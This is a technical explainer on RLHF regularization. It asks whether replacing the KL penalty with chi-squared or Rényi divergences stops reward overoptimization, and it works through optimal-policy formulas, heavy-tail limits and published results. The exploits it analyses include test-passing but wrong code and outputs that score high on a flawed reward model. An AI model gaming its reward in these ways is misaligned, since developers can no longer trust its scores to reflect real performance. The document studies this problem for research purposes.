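# Does replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence prevent reward overoptimization, or only move the point where it begins?

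## What is the disagreement about?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts how a language model behaves. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores higher. Some developers replace the reward model with an automatic check, such as a program that runs the language model's code against a set of tests. Either way, the score is a stand-in for what the developers want.

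A reward that stands in for the goal can rise while the goal itself suffers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The designer wants short journeys and rewards average speed, since faster traffic usually means shorter journeys. After training, the self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moves freely and average speed rises, but the cars stuck on the ramps never get on. The true score, which penalizes commute time, is about −57,000, compared with about −2,300 for cars that imitate human drivers. An output that earns a high reward but gives a poor result is an exploit. For a language model, an exploit might be code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit, an example from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and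 Lin, 2026).

Developers usually guard against exploits by penalizing the model for moving far from its starting point. They typically measure this distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Some researchers think a different measure would prevent exploits much better. Others think the choice of measure matters little compared with the quality of the reward.

### The objective and its penalty

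A policy is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given a prompt. Let π0 be the base policy, meaning the model before reward training, and π the policy that training produces. Let U be the proxy reward, the imperfect score that training maximizes, and V the true reward, what the designer wants. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

E[U] − β·D(π‖π0)

where E[U] is the average proxy reward of outputs drawn from π, D is a measure of distance from the base policy, and β is the penalty strength. A smaller β means a weaker penalty. The reason for staying close, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, explain it, is that the reward model's errors ought to be small on outputs like those it learned from.

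The candidates for D differ in how they treat the density ratio, which is how many times more likely an output is under π than under π0. Call it w. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages f(w) over outputs of the base policy. KL is the case f(x) = x log x. Chi-squared is the case f(x) = ½(x−1)². (Some authors leave out the ½, which only rescales β.)

The two can be far apart. Suppose the base policy produces some exploit once in a million answers and the trained policy produces it once in a hundred, with the other answers keeping their relative proportions. The density ratio of the exploit is then 10,000.

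- KL is 0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99/0.999999), which is about 0.082.
- Chi-squared is ½ × (0.01²/0.000001 + 0.99²/0.999999 − 1), which is about 50.

If the exploit is instead a thousand times rarer under the base policy, at one in a billion, and the trained policy still produces it once in a hundred, KL rises to about 0.15, not quite double, while chi-squared rises to about 50,000. KL grows with the logarithm of the density ratio and chi-squared with the ratio itself, so the two penalties differ greatly for a policy that concentrates on something the base model almost never says.

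Chi-squared belongs to a family. A power divergence of order α is an f-divergence in which f grows like the density ratio to the power α, and chi-squared has α = 2. The Rényi divergence of order α, which several of the papers use, is

(1/(α−1)) · log E[w^α]

with the average again taken over the base policy. It is an increasing function of the power divergence of the same order. It approaches KL as α falls to 1, and as α grows without limit it approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio. Limiting that extreme case amounts to a ratio cap, a hard limit on the density ratio of every output.

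Designers can also replace the penalty term with a divergence budget, maximizing E[U] subject to D ≤ ε. A policy that is optimal under a penalty is also optimal for a budget equal to its own divergence, because any policy with a higher average proxy reward and no more divergence would have scored better under the penalty too. In practice, trainers often adjust β during a run to hold the KL near a target, which makes the two forms even more similar. The distinction still matters for interpreting theorems, because a guarantee for a fixed ε covers a policy that stays within a fixed distance, whereas a penalty imposes no such limit as β shrinks toward zero.

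### Errors, tails and overoptimization

The proxy's error is X = U − V. Much of the theory depends on how often X takes extreme values under the base policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential; formally, e^(tx) P(X > x) → ∞ as x → ∞ for every t > 0. Log-normal distributions and power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

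Tail weight affects what you can infer from a very high score. If V is light-tailed and X is heavy-tailed and independent of V, an output with a very high U most likely has a large error and ordinary quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that in the heavy-tailed case a policy can reach any average proxy reward while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays as close to zero as one likes.

Strictly, no real reward model has a heavy tail, because a model with a finite context window accepts finitely many inputs and so its scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues therefore use a looser definition, calling a reward or error effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well over the range it covers. Whether real reward models meet this looser definition is an empirical question.

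Training can also lower true reward when every tail is light, if outputs with large errors tend to be bad outputs, so that X and V are dependent. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this explains the best-known measurements of overoptimization, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive for that many measurements, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of human judges and trained against weaker imitations of it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarizes their result as a gold reward that rises roughly with the square root of the KL distance from the base policy and then declines.

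Overoptimization is a fall in true reward while proxy reward keeps rising. The turning point is the penalty strength or distance at which this fall begins, and the peak true reward is the highest true reward reached at any penalty strength. Laidlaw and colleagues speak of reward hacking only when the trained policy does worse than the base policy, so a model can be well past its turning point without meeting their definition.

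### The two positions

Proponents of other divergences focus on how strongly the penalty discourages rare exploits. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that KL is too lenient toward outputs the base policy would almost never produce, which is how a KL-trained model can end up writing nonsense. They also prove that if proxy and true reward correlate under the base policy, then, after rescaling, the gain in true reward is at least the proxy gain minus a term that grows with the square root of the chi-squared divergence.

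Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) give a statistical argument for the chi-squared penalty in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. A reward model that is accurate on average over the base policy's outputs may be less accurate on another policy's outputs, and they show that the chi-squared divergence between the two policies bounds the loss of accuracy. Penalizing this divergence therefore restrains the policy in proportion to the designer's uncertainty about the reward on its outputs, while a KL penalty has no comparable interpretation. They also construct a small example in which KL fails at every penalty strength β, because a weak penalty lets the policy exploit the reward model's error and a strong one keeps it from learning.

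Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim about tails in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They prove that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, a Rényi budget of order above 1 keeps the gain in proxy reward finite, where a KL budget can fail to. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards, gold reward rose and then collapsed under KL, but mostly rose and levelled off under Rényi budgets of higher order. The view that KL training is not robust enough has spread, and *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) treats it as established, attributing this to sparse data that forces the reward model to extrapolate.

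Skeptics answer that the penalty's effect depends on its weight, β. As β shrinks, the penalty term fades from the objective, whichever divergence it uses. The policy then moves toward whatever output scores highest, and whether that output is good depends on the reward model. Huang and colleagues concede that as β goes to zero, their chi-squared policy and the KL policy both end up at the top-scoring output.

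Three papers support the skeptics, who doubt that replacing the KL penalty prevents overoptimization. In one, Kwa and colleagues replaced the penalty with a different model of optimization, keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold, and found that heavy-tailed errors make this method fail too. They take this as a sign that the failure is "not just a problem of KL", though they leave open that some other scheme would work.

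Moya and colleagues study pass/fail rewards. Suppose the reward accepts two answers, one right and one wrong, and we switch which one is right. The reward does not change, and neither does any penalty computed from the policy and the reward. Such a penalty therefore cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes sacrificing correct answers. That guarantee requires extra information about correctness. This is a worst-case result, and they say a penalty may still help on particular tasks.

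*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) reports experiments in four simulated environments, including the traffic one, that used preferences between pairs of runs to correct the proxy reward. The repaired rewards produced better policies than the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence penalties applied to the uncorrected reward. The comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the repair had new information about the designer's wishes (simulated from the true reward) and the penalty had none. But the skeptics' objection is roughly that a penalty lacks this information.

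Most of these results are compatible, because the proponents' guarantees apply to a fixed budget or a well-chosen β, while the skeptics' limiting argument is about what happens as β goes to zero. Much of the disagreement is about what skeptics mean when they say a new penalty "only moves the threshold", which can mean at least three things.

### What "only moves the threshold" can mean

In its strongest form, the claim that a new penalty only moves the point where overoptimization begins means that the penalty produces exactly the same policies as KL, but at different values of β. If lowering β from a very large value to zero produces the same sequence of policies under both penalties, switching between them does nothing that changing β could not.

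For a single prompt with a pass/fail reward, relabelling is exactly right. Two outputs with the same score must get the same density ratio at the optimum, because evening out the ratios within a score leaves E[U] unchanged and lowers any f-divergence with a strictly convex f. So there is one ratio for passes and one for failures. The probabilities have to sum to one, which fixes the second ratio once the first is known. Every such penalty then moves along the same line, from the base policy toward all passes, and β only says how far. (With many prompts and one shared β, the penalties can still divide the effort among prompts differently.)

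With three possible scores, changing β can no longer turn the KL policy into the chi-squared one. At the optimum, f′(w) = (U − c)/β for every output that keeps some probability, where c is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Under KL, f′ is log w + 1, so each extra point of score multiplies the density ratio w by a fixed factor. Under chi-squared, f′ is w − 1, so each extra point adds a fixed amount. Take outputs scoring 0, 1 and 2, and choose each β so that the middle output's ratio is three times the lowest's. The three ratios are then in the proportion 1 : 3 : 9 under KL and 1 : 3 : 5 under chi-squared. If the output scoring 2 is the exploit, the two policies treat it quite differently, even though they agree on the relative ratios of the other two outputs.

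In a weaker sense, a new penalty only moves the point where overoptimization begins if its peak true reward is the same as KL's, even if the two penalties produce different policies and reach their peaks at different points. A designer who could measure true reward and stop at the best β would then gain nothing by switching. A designer who cannot measure it might still prefer the new penalty if true reward stays near its peak over a wider range of β, which Laidlaw and colleagues report for chi-squared.

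To test whether the peak rises, an experiment has to tune the strength of each penalty separately and compare the best results, as Laidlaw and colleagues do. Zhang and colleagues instead held β at 1 for every order. Rényi divergence never decreases as the order increases, so at the same β a higher order penalizes any given policy at least as much. Some of their runs that levelled off may therefore not have reached a turning point.

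In the last meaning, the point that moves is the tail limit, the heaviest error tail for which a small divergence budget still bounds the gain in proxy reward. For KL, the limit is exponential tails. For chi-squared, the bound holds for any error with finite variance, which includes many heavy-tailed distributions, and fails beyond that. In this sense, changing the penalty moves the limit without removing it. But calling this "only" a move understates the change for errors between the two limits, where a KL budget of any size allows unlimited proxy reward and a small chi-squared budget does not.

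The answer depends on the errors and can differ among these three meanings. With pass/fail rewards on a single prompt, the skeptic is right about relabelling and therefore about the peak, and the tail limit doesn't matter because the error cannot exceed 1. With light-tailed errors that depend on quality, KL is already within its tail limit but overoptimization can still happen, so whether another penalty raises the peak is a separate question. With errors between the two tail limits, the proponent is right that chi-squared gives a protection KL lacks. But that protection only caps proxy reward, and a policy could reach the cap through errors alone, with no gain in true reward.

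## Why would every penalty fail once it is weak enough?

The skeptics' case concerns what happens as β shrinks. Much of it can be settled with algebra, because the policy that maximizes E[U] − β·D has an explicit formula for every f-divergence.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt. A policy then amounts to a density ratio w for each output, with w ≥ 0 and an average of 1 over the base policy. Writing E₀ for that average, the objective is

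E₀[w·U] − β·E₀[f(w)]

Suppose we raise the ratio of one output slightly. Per unit of base probability, this adds U to the first term and costs β·f′(w) in the second. The extra probability has to come from other outputs. At the optimum no such transfer helps, so U − β·f′(w) has the same value λ for every output that keeps any probability (λ is the constant c of the previous section). Solving for w gives

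w = (f′)⁻¹((U − λ)/β)

If an output's score U is so low that U − β·f′(0) is below λ, the optimal policy never produces it (w = 0). The multiplier λ is set so that the ratios w average 1, so it varies from prompt to prompt with the distribution of the base policy's scores.

*$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* and Zhang and Ba's *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) both give this formula for language models. Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026) prove it in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization* for another setting, where the two distributions are over candidate models and training error replaces reward.

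To compare orders on an equal footing, take f(x) = (x^α − αx + α − 1)/(α(α − 1)). At α = 2 this is the chi-squared function ½(x − 1)², and as α falls to 1 the divergence becomes KL. The optimal ratios are:

- KL: w = e^(U/β) / E₀[e^(U/β)], which is exponential in the score.
- Chi-squared: w = 1 + (U − λ)/β, which is linear in the score, or 0 where this expression is negative.
- Order α: w = (1 + (α − 1)(U − λ)/β)^(1/(α−1)), or 0 where the bracket is negative.

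Suppose the scores on a prompt run from 0 to R. Then λ cannot be negative, because every ratio would exceed 1. The largest possible ratio is therefore e^(R/β) under KL but only 1 + R/β under chi-squared. With R = 10 and β = 1, the ratio can be at most about 22,000 under KL, 36 under order 1.5, 11 under chi-squared and 4.6 under order 3. Huang and colleagues prove the KL and chi-squared bounds up to constant factors, and they base their case for chi-squared on this difference.

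KL never reduces an output's probability to zero, but chi-squared does once β is smaller than the gap between the average and lowest scores. Until then, λ is the average score. The cutoff causes problems for algorithms that train directly on preferences, because scores and ratios no longer correspond one to one. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL term to the chi-squared penalty, which makes the ratio roughly linear for high scores and exponential for low ones. *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* restricts its guarantees to functions f that rule out zero ratios, which excludes plain chi-squared.

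The formula holds for a divergence between whole outputs, but much recent training applies KL token by token. Zhang and Ba show that the two give different gradients, because only the whole-sequence version penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. A token-level run therefore may not end at the exponential policy above, even with unlimited training.

### As the penalty vanishes

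Let U* be the highest score the base policy can produce on a prompt, and let q be the base probability of an output with that score. Consider the policy that always gives one of these outputs, in their original proportions. Its divergence D* is finite: log(1/q) for KL and ½(1/q − 1) for chi-squared. The optimal policy does at least as well on the penalized objective, so

E[U] − β·D ≥ U* − β·D*

Since D is never negative, the optimal policy's average score falls short of U* by at most β·D*. This shortfall goes to zero as β does, for any choice of divergence. If the top-scoring output is an exploit, the policy will therefore produce it almost every time once β is small enough.

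This argument applies to every output except those the base policy cannot produce. Daunas and colleagues prove that, for any f-divergence, the solution gives zero probability to any output that has zero probability under the reference distribution. This offers little protection for language models, because their final layer gives every token some positive probability, which makes practically any string possible.

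An older result generalizes the skeptics' worry. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They show that, over all stochastic policies, a proxy can be unhackable only if it or the true reward is constant. The same is true near the base policy. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so if some direction raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, a small step from the base in that direction does too. But this shows only that a harmful direction exists, and the direction in which a penalized optimum moves may be harmless for a long way.

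The bound β·D* also indicates how small a β is enough for the penalty to fail. If q is one in a million, D* is about 13.8 for KL and about 500,000 for chi-squared.

### A single exploit

Suppose an exploit has base probability q = 10⁻⁶ and proxy reward 10, and every other output has reward 0. All the other outputs share one ratio, so the exploit's probability p describes the whole policy. Subtracting the optimality condition for the other outputs from the condition for the exploit removes λ:

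10/β = f′(p/q) − f′((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The exploit makes up half of the outputs when the two ratios are 500,000 and 0.5. Under KL, the right-hand side is then log(500,000) − log(0.5) ≈ 13.8, so β ≈ 0.72. Under chi-squared, it is 500,000 − 0.5, so β ≈ 2×10⁻⁵. The table gives the β at which the exploit reaches each of three shares of the outputs. It includes forward KL, which is KL with its arguments swapped, so f(x) = −log x.

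| Penalty | Exploit at 1% | Exploit at 50% | Exploit at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 9.9 | 5.0 | 0.10 |
| KL | 1.08 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Order 1.5 | 0.051 | 0.0071 | 0.0050 |
| Chi-squared | 1.0×10⁻³ | 2.0×10⁻⁵ | 1.0×10⁻⁵ |

Every row passes through the same policies, so a designer who knew p could not tell which penalty had produced it.

As the penalty weakens, the exploit takes over more abruptly under KL than under chi-squared. Under KL, halving β from 1.08 to 0.54 raises the exploit's share of outputs from 1% to 99%. Under chi-squared, the share is roughly 10q/β, so halving β only doubles it, and going from 1% to 99% takes a hundredfold cut. Misjudging β by a factor of two is therefore much worse with KL, at least near the threshold.

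To make up half the outputs at a given β, the exploit needs a reward of β·log(1/q) under KL and about β/(2q) under chi-squared. At β = 1, a one-in-a-million exploit needs a reward of about 14 under KL and about 500,000 under chi-squared. If a reward model's scores stay within a range of a few tens, the exploit cannot reach half the outputs under chi-squared unless β is drastically smaller.

Rarity here means how rarely the base policy produces any output with a given score. Any one long answer is extremely improbable, but outputs with the same score share the same ratio. Favoring ordinary good answers therefore incurs only a small penalty if together they make up a tenth of what the base policy writes.

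The example has no good output to gain, so the best policy is the base policy and a penalty can only limit the damage. It therefore doesn't show that a chi-squared β of 0.01 is a sensible choice. Testing whether chi-squared keeps the exploit down while still allowing useful improvement requires at least three outcomes, and a later section works through such an example.

### Pass/fail rewards

The same algebra covers any reward that only accepts or rejects. Let q be the probability that the base policy passes and let a pass earn 1. Under KL the odds of passing are

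p/(1 − p) = e^(1/β) · q/(1 − q)

and under chi-squared

p = q + q(1 − q)/β

until p reaches 1. For each β in one formula there is a β in the other that gives the same pass rate, and hence the same policy.

On a single prompt, this rules out a turning point. All passing answers share one ratio, so the fraction of them that are wrong stays at its base value, as does the fraction of failing answers that are right. Average true reward is therefore linear in p. As p increases to 1, it rises steadily if passing answers are on average better than failing ones under the base policy, and falls steadily if they are worse.

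When several prompts share one β, true reward can rise on some and fall on others, so a turning point becomes possible and the choice of penalty starts to matter. Suppose the base policy passes an easy prompt 10% of the time and a hard one once in a million tries. Raising the easy prompt's pass rate to 99% takes β ≈ 0.147 under KL and β ≈ 0.101 under chi-squared. With those values, the hard prompt's pass rate is about 0.09% under KL and about 0.001% under chi-squared, roughly eighty times lower.

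This favors chi-squared if the model cannot solve the hard prompt and passes only by fooling the tests, because chi-squared then produces far fewer exploits for the same gain on the easy prompt. If the rare passes are genuine solutions, chi-squared has mostly prevented the model from learning them.

### Ranking and rescaling

Because f is convex, f′ and its inverse never decrease, so the density ratio never falls as the score rises. If an exploit outscores an honest answer, training therefore multiplies the exploit's probability by at least as large a factor as the honest answer's, for every f-divergence and every β.

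A different f can shrink the difference between the factors that multiply each answer's base probability. Suppose an exploit scores 10 and an honest answer scores 9, with β = 1 and an average score near zero. The exploit's factor is e ≈ 2.7 times the honest answer's under KL, but only 1.1 times under chi-squared. If the honest answer starts at 10% and the exploit at one in a million, the exploit stays negligible. The penalty works by preserving the exploit's rarity under the base policy, so it cannot protect against an exploit that the base policy already produces often.

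A separate objection concerns what β means. Multiplying every reward by a constant k has the same effect as dividing β by k, because

k·E[U] − β·D = k·(E[U] − (β/k)·D)

Zhang and Ba use this fact to absorb β into the reward in their derivations. A penalty strength is therefore meaningful only relative to the scale of the reward model's scores. If retraining the reward model doubles the spread of its scores, the effective penalty halves even though β stays the same. Adding a constant to all scores on a prompt changes nothing, as *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* notes.

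A hard budget is immune to this problem. Maximizing k·E[U] subject to D ≤ ε gives the same policy for every positive k. In the single-exploit example, a KL budget of 1 caps the exploit at about 9.5% of outputs and a chi-squared budget of 1 caps it at about 0.14%, whether its reward is 10 or 10 million. (A budget of 1 does not mean the same thing in the two measures, so the comparison only illustrates the principle.)

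A penalty with coefficient β gives the same policy as a matching divergence budget ε, but the ε that matches a given β changes whenever the reward does. The rescaling objection therefore largely doesn't apply to a trainer who adjusts β to hold the divergence near a target.

### The first step away from the base policy

When β is large, the optimal policy stays close to the base policy and all the ratios are near 1. Write w = 1 + δ. Then f(w) is approximately f′(1)·δ + ½f″(1)·δ², and the linear term averages to zero because the ratios average 1. So

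D ≈ ½·f″(1)·E₀[δ²]

which is the chi-squared divergence times a constant. Near the base policy, then, all smooth f-divergences agree up to scale. (Total variation, with f(x) = ½|x − 1|, has a corner at 1 and is an exception.) The optimal ratio is w ≈ 1 + (U − E₀[U])/(β·f″(1)). Multiplying by V and averaging gives the change in true reward:

E[V] − E₀[V] ≈ Cov(U, V)/(β·f″(1))

where the covariance is over outputs of the base policy. Changing f alters only the constant f″(1), and a change of β undoes that. If the covariance is negative, true reward falls from the start under every smooth penalty. If it is positive, true reward rises at first under all of them.

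Laidlaw and colleagues count a reward as a proxy only if its correlation r with the true reward is positive under the base policy, and they find that a stronger correlation permits a weaker penalty. In the expansion, D ≈ Var(U)/(2β²·f″(1)), so the gain in true reward is approximately r·SD(V)·√(2D/f″(1)), where SD(V) is the standard deviation of V under the base policy. The gain is proportional to r and grows with the square root of the divergence, which is roughly the early shape that Gao and colleagues measured.

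The approximation requires (U − E₀[U])/β to be small even for the highest-scoring outputs, so it breaks down for rare exploits. In the single-exploit example at β = 1, the exploit's density ratio is 11 under the linear formula but about 21,600 at the true KL optimum. If the scores are heavy-tailed and unbounded, the average E₀[e^(U/β)] is infinite at every β, so the KL optimum does not exist.

Further from the base policy, we can follow the true reward exactly. Let t = 1/β, so that a larger t means stronger optimization, and write the optimum as w = h(t·U − μ), where h is the inverse of f′ and μ = λ/β. Differentiating with respect to t gives h′·(U − μ′). The ratios must keep averaging 1, so μ′ is the average of U under the weights h′, and h′ equals 1/f″(w). The slope of the true reward is therefore

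dE[V]/dt = E₀[1/f″(w)] · Cov(U, V)

where the covariance is now over the base policy reweighted by 1/f″(w). Under KL, 1/f″(w) is w, so the covariance is over the outputs of the trained policy itself. Under chi-squared, 1/f″(w) is 1, so the covariance is over the base policy's outputs, leaving out any that the cutoff has dropped.

Until the cutoff drops any outputs, the slope under chi-squared is constant, so true reward changes linearly with 1/β. This means overoptimization cannot begin until β is smaller than the gap between the average and lowest scores on some prompt. Under KL it can begin at any point, because the trained policy's outputs shift toward high scores from the start, which can take the covariance to zero. The penalties' agreement at the first step is therefore a poor guide to where true reward starts to fall under each one.

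Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the covariance condition for a method that involves no training. The method draws several answers from the base model and picks one with probability exponential in its proxy score. True reward peaks where its covariance with the proxy's percentile rank reaches zero. Their procedure for finding this peak requires true-reward scores, or scores from a much stronger judge, on a calibration sample, so a designer who has only the proxy cannot find the peak this way, whichever penalty is in use.

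True reward can change direction more than once as optimization strengthens, so Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that it does so at most once for any bounded true reward is too general. Suppose true reward is 1 for outputs between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of proxy score, 2 for the top 0.001%, and 0 for everything else. Suppose also that each output is weighted by e^(su), where u is its percentile rank between 0 and 1 and s is the strength of selection. Average true reward is then about 0.1 at s = 0, 0.9 at s = 100 and 0.2 at s = 10,000, and it approaches 2 as s grows further. A true reward that rises and falls repeatedly along the proxy scale can produce several turning points, so a decline in one experiment does not prove that stronger optimization would keep lowering true reward.

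### Reshaping the reward instead

Since each penalty gives its own ratio for a given score, we can ask which reward would make KL produce another penalty's policy. Under KL the logarithm of the ratio equals the reward divided by β, up to a constant. So the required reward is β times the logarithm of the other penalty's ratio:

Ũ = β·log[(f′)⁻¹((U − λ)/β)] + constant

Zhang and Ba tabulate this transform for six divergences. Daunas and colleagues prove the equivalence in both directions for strictly convex, differentiable f, extending a result that Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalence of Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization on the Family of f-Divergences*, had already stated in short form. For chi-squared the transform is

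Ũ = β·log(1 + (U − λ)/β) + constant

Switching from KL to chi-squared therefore has the same effect as keeping KL and compressing high scores logarithmically. With β = 1 and an average score near zero, scores of 1, 10 and 100 become 0.69, 2.4 and 4.6. The match is exact only for outputs that chi-squared gives nonzero probability, because KL would need a reward of minus infinity to give an output zero probability.

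Switching from KL to another f-divergence is not always safer, because not every alternative compresses high rewards. Zhang and Ba prove that replacing ordinary KL with forward KL amounts to applying a convex transform to the reward, which amplifies high rewards. That is why, in the table above, the exploit reaches half the outputs at β = 5 under forward KL, well before it does under KL.

The transform depends on the prompt through λ. With β = 1 again, on a prompt whose average score is 0, the difference between scores of 5 and 10 counts as log(11/6) ≈ 0.6. On a prompt whose average score is 5, and where no score is low enough for the cutoff to matter, the same difference counts as log(6) ≈ 1.8. So no fixed rescaling of the reward model's output reproduces chi-squared on every prompt. A trainer would have to estimate λ for each prompt, although where the cutoff has no effect, this only means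 averaging the scores of some base-policy samples.

Huang and colleagues use the more general fact that any policy that gives every output some probability is optimal under the f-divergence penalty for the reward β·f′(w). Every such policy is therefore optimal under the KL penalty for some reward and under the chi-squared penalty for some other reward, so in principle either penalty can produce any of these policies.

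Fixing the penalty and fixing the reward are therefore more alike than the two sides of the dispute suggest. A proponent of chi-squared is recommending that the reward give less credit to scores far above what the base policy usually earns on the same prompt. A skeptic who would rather cap or compress a reward model's extreme scores is proposing something close to a change of divergence.

The equivalence is limited, though, because every transform that a change of f can produce preserves the order of the scores on a prompt. Unlike a change of f, a reward correction based on new human judgments, such as the one Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested, can put an exploit below an honest answer that it used to outscore.

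## Can a different penalty tolerate heavier-tailed errors?

The argument that every penalty fails once β is small enough depends on some output having the highest score. If scores have a heavy tail with no upper limit, KL fails at every β, and the choice of divergence matters much more.

### A large gain at almost no KL cost

Kwa and colleagues call this failure "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it. Their proof starts with the distribution of proxy reward under the base policy, shifted so that its average is zero. For a target c and a threshold t larger than c, they multiply the probability of every output scoring above t by a common factor, so that together these outputs have probability c/t, and scale the other probabilities down so that the total stays 1.

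The average reward rises to about c or more, because the policy has moved a probability of nearly c/t from outputs whose rewards average below zero to outputs whose rewards average above t.

To find the cost, let q be the base probability of scoring above t. The KL divergence is

(c/t)·log((c/t)/q) + (1 − c/t)·log((1 − c/t)/(1 − q))

The second term goes to zero as t grows. The first is at most (c/t)·log(1/q), since c/t is below 1. By the definition of a heavy tail, for any s > 0, q is eventually larger than e^(−st), so log(1/q) is less than st and the first term is less than cs. Since s can be arbitrarily small, the KL divergence goes to zero while the gain stays at c or above. Since c was arbitrary, a policy can reach any average reward within any KL budget.

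Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models by multiplying the probability of each complete output by a factor that depends only on its score. The KL divergence between the reweighted and original policies then equals the KL divergence between their score distributions. This works because a language model builds its output by appending tokens and the reward depends only on the finished text.

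### What this implies for true reward

The theorem shows that such policies exist. It doesn't show that training finds them, or that true reward falls.

A second theorem shows that if the true reward V is light-tailed, a policy whose KL divergence from the base policy is close to zero cannot have an average true reward much above the base policy's. Together, the two theorems imply that some policies have an enormous proxy reward and almost no divergence, but little or no improvement in true reward. If V is also heavy-tailed, a small KL divergence hardly constrains it either, and true reward could take any value.

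The second theorem also limits only how far V can rise, not how far it can fall, because the definition of a heavy tail concerns only high values. Suppose the outputs that score above t have a true reward of about −t. A policy that produces them with probability c/t then lowers average true reward by about c, with the same vanishing KL divergence. Ruling this out requires the lower tail of V to be light as well.

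Kwa and colleagues also note that these policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. Since the KL-penalized objective has no maximum when the proxy is heavy-tailed, the outcome depends on the dynamics of training. The divergence could shrink to zero, leaving true reward at its base level, but they think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence both grow without limit, which could let true reward grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that caps the KL or adjusts β to hold it near a target, where they expect true reward to stay near its base level. In their toy model of this case, a policy can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward and how extreme the exploits are. They argue that once the proxy reward is large, giving up quality is the best way to free up KL for more extreme exploits.

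This last step is a conjecture, and one reason to doubt it is that exploitation at a large enough t uses almost none of the KL budget. A policy could therefore use nearly all of the budget on better answers and still exploit the reward. Whether it would do so depends on how strongly the training algorithm optimizes for a small gain from quality when exploits offer a much larger one.

### The same construction under chi-squared

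Now give the proxy reward a Pareto tail, P(X > t) = t^(−a), with a > 1 so that the average is finite. A smaller a means a heavier tail. Moving probability c/t onto the outputs above t multiplies their density by c·t^(a−1). The costs are then:

- KL: about c(a − 1)·log(t)/t, which goes to zero for every a.
- Chi-squared: about ½c²·t^(a−2), which goes to zero only if a is below 2.
- Order α: proportional to c^α·t^(a(α−1)−α), which goes to zero only if a is below α/(α − 1).

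The table shows exact penalties for c = 10. The average reward rises by about 30 when a = 1.5 and by about 15 when a = 3.

| Threshold t | KL, a = 1.5 | Chi-squared, a = 1.5 | KL, a = 3 | Chi-squared, a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 4.9 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0059 | 0.50 | 0.020 | 500,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00008 | 0.050 | 0.0003 | 50,000,000 |

With a = 1.5, the KL and chi-squared penalties both shrink as exploits become rarer and more extreme. With a = 3, the KL penalty still shrinks, but the chi-squared penalty grows.

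A chi-squared penalty still fails at exactly a = 2, even though the divergence in this construction stays constant at about ½c². If we divide the tail into N bands, each starting at twice the score of the one before, and move probability c/t onto the band starting at t, each band adds roughly c to the average reward and c² to the divergence. With c = N^(−3/4), the total added reward is of order N^(1/4), which grows without limit as N increases, while the total divergence is of order N^(−1/2), which shrinks to zero.

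The Weibull tail, P(X > t) = exp(−t^θ), is heavy when θ is below 1 but lighter than any Pareto tail. In that case the KL penalty is about c·t^(θ−1), which still goes to zero as t grows. The chi-squared penalty is about ½(c/t)²·exp(t^θ), which eventually grows without bound, as does the penalty at every order above 1. With θ = ½, c = 10 and t = 10,000, the KL penalty is about 0.09 and the chi-squared penalty is about 10³⁷. The log-normal distribution behaves the same way, so the tail limit for orders only slightly above 1 already covers both.

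### The tail limit of each penalty

The construction shows when a penalty fails. To show when it works, let f* be the convex conjugate of f, meaning that f*(y) is the largest value of xy − f(x) over x ≥ 0. Then w·y ≤ f(w) + f*(y) for any ratio w and any number y. Set y = s(U − μ), where μ is the base policy's average proxy reward and s is any positive number, and average over the base policy:

E[U] − μ ≤ (D + E₀[f*(s(U − μ))])/s

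The gain is therefore finite under any finite budget if E₀[f*(s(U − μ))] is finite for some s. The bound also shrinks to zero with the budget if f is written so that f′(1) = 0, which adds a multiple of x − 1 and leaves the divergence unchanged. If the expectation is infinite for every s, even a tiny budget allows an unlimited gain.

For KL, f* grows exponentially, so the reward needs a finite exponential moment (E₀[e^(sU)] is finite for some s > 0). For a divergence of order α, f* grows like its argument raised to the power α/(α − 1), so the reward needs a finite moment of that order.

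| Penalty | What must be finite under the base policy | Pareto tails covered | Weibull tails covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon, forward KL | The highest reward | None | None |
| KL | An exponential moment | None | θ ≥ 1 |
| Order 1.5 | The third moment | a > 3 | All |
| Chi-squared | The variance | a > 2 | All |
| Order 3 | The moment of order 1.5 | a > 1.5 | All |
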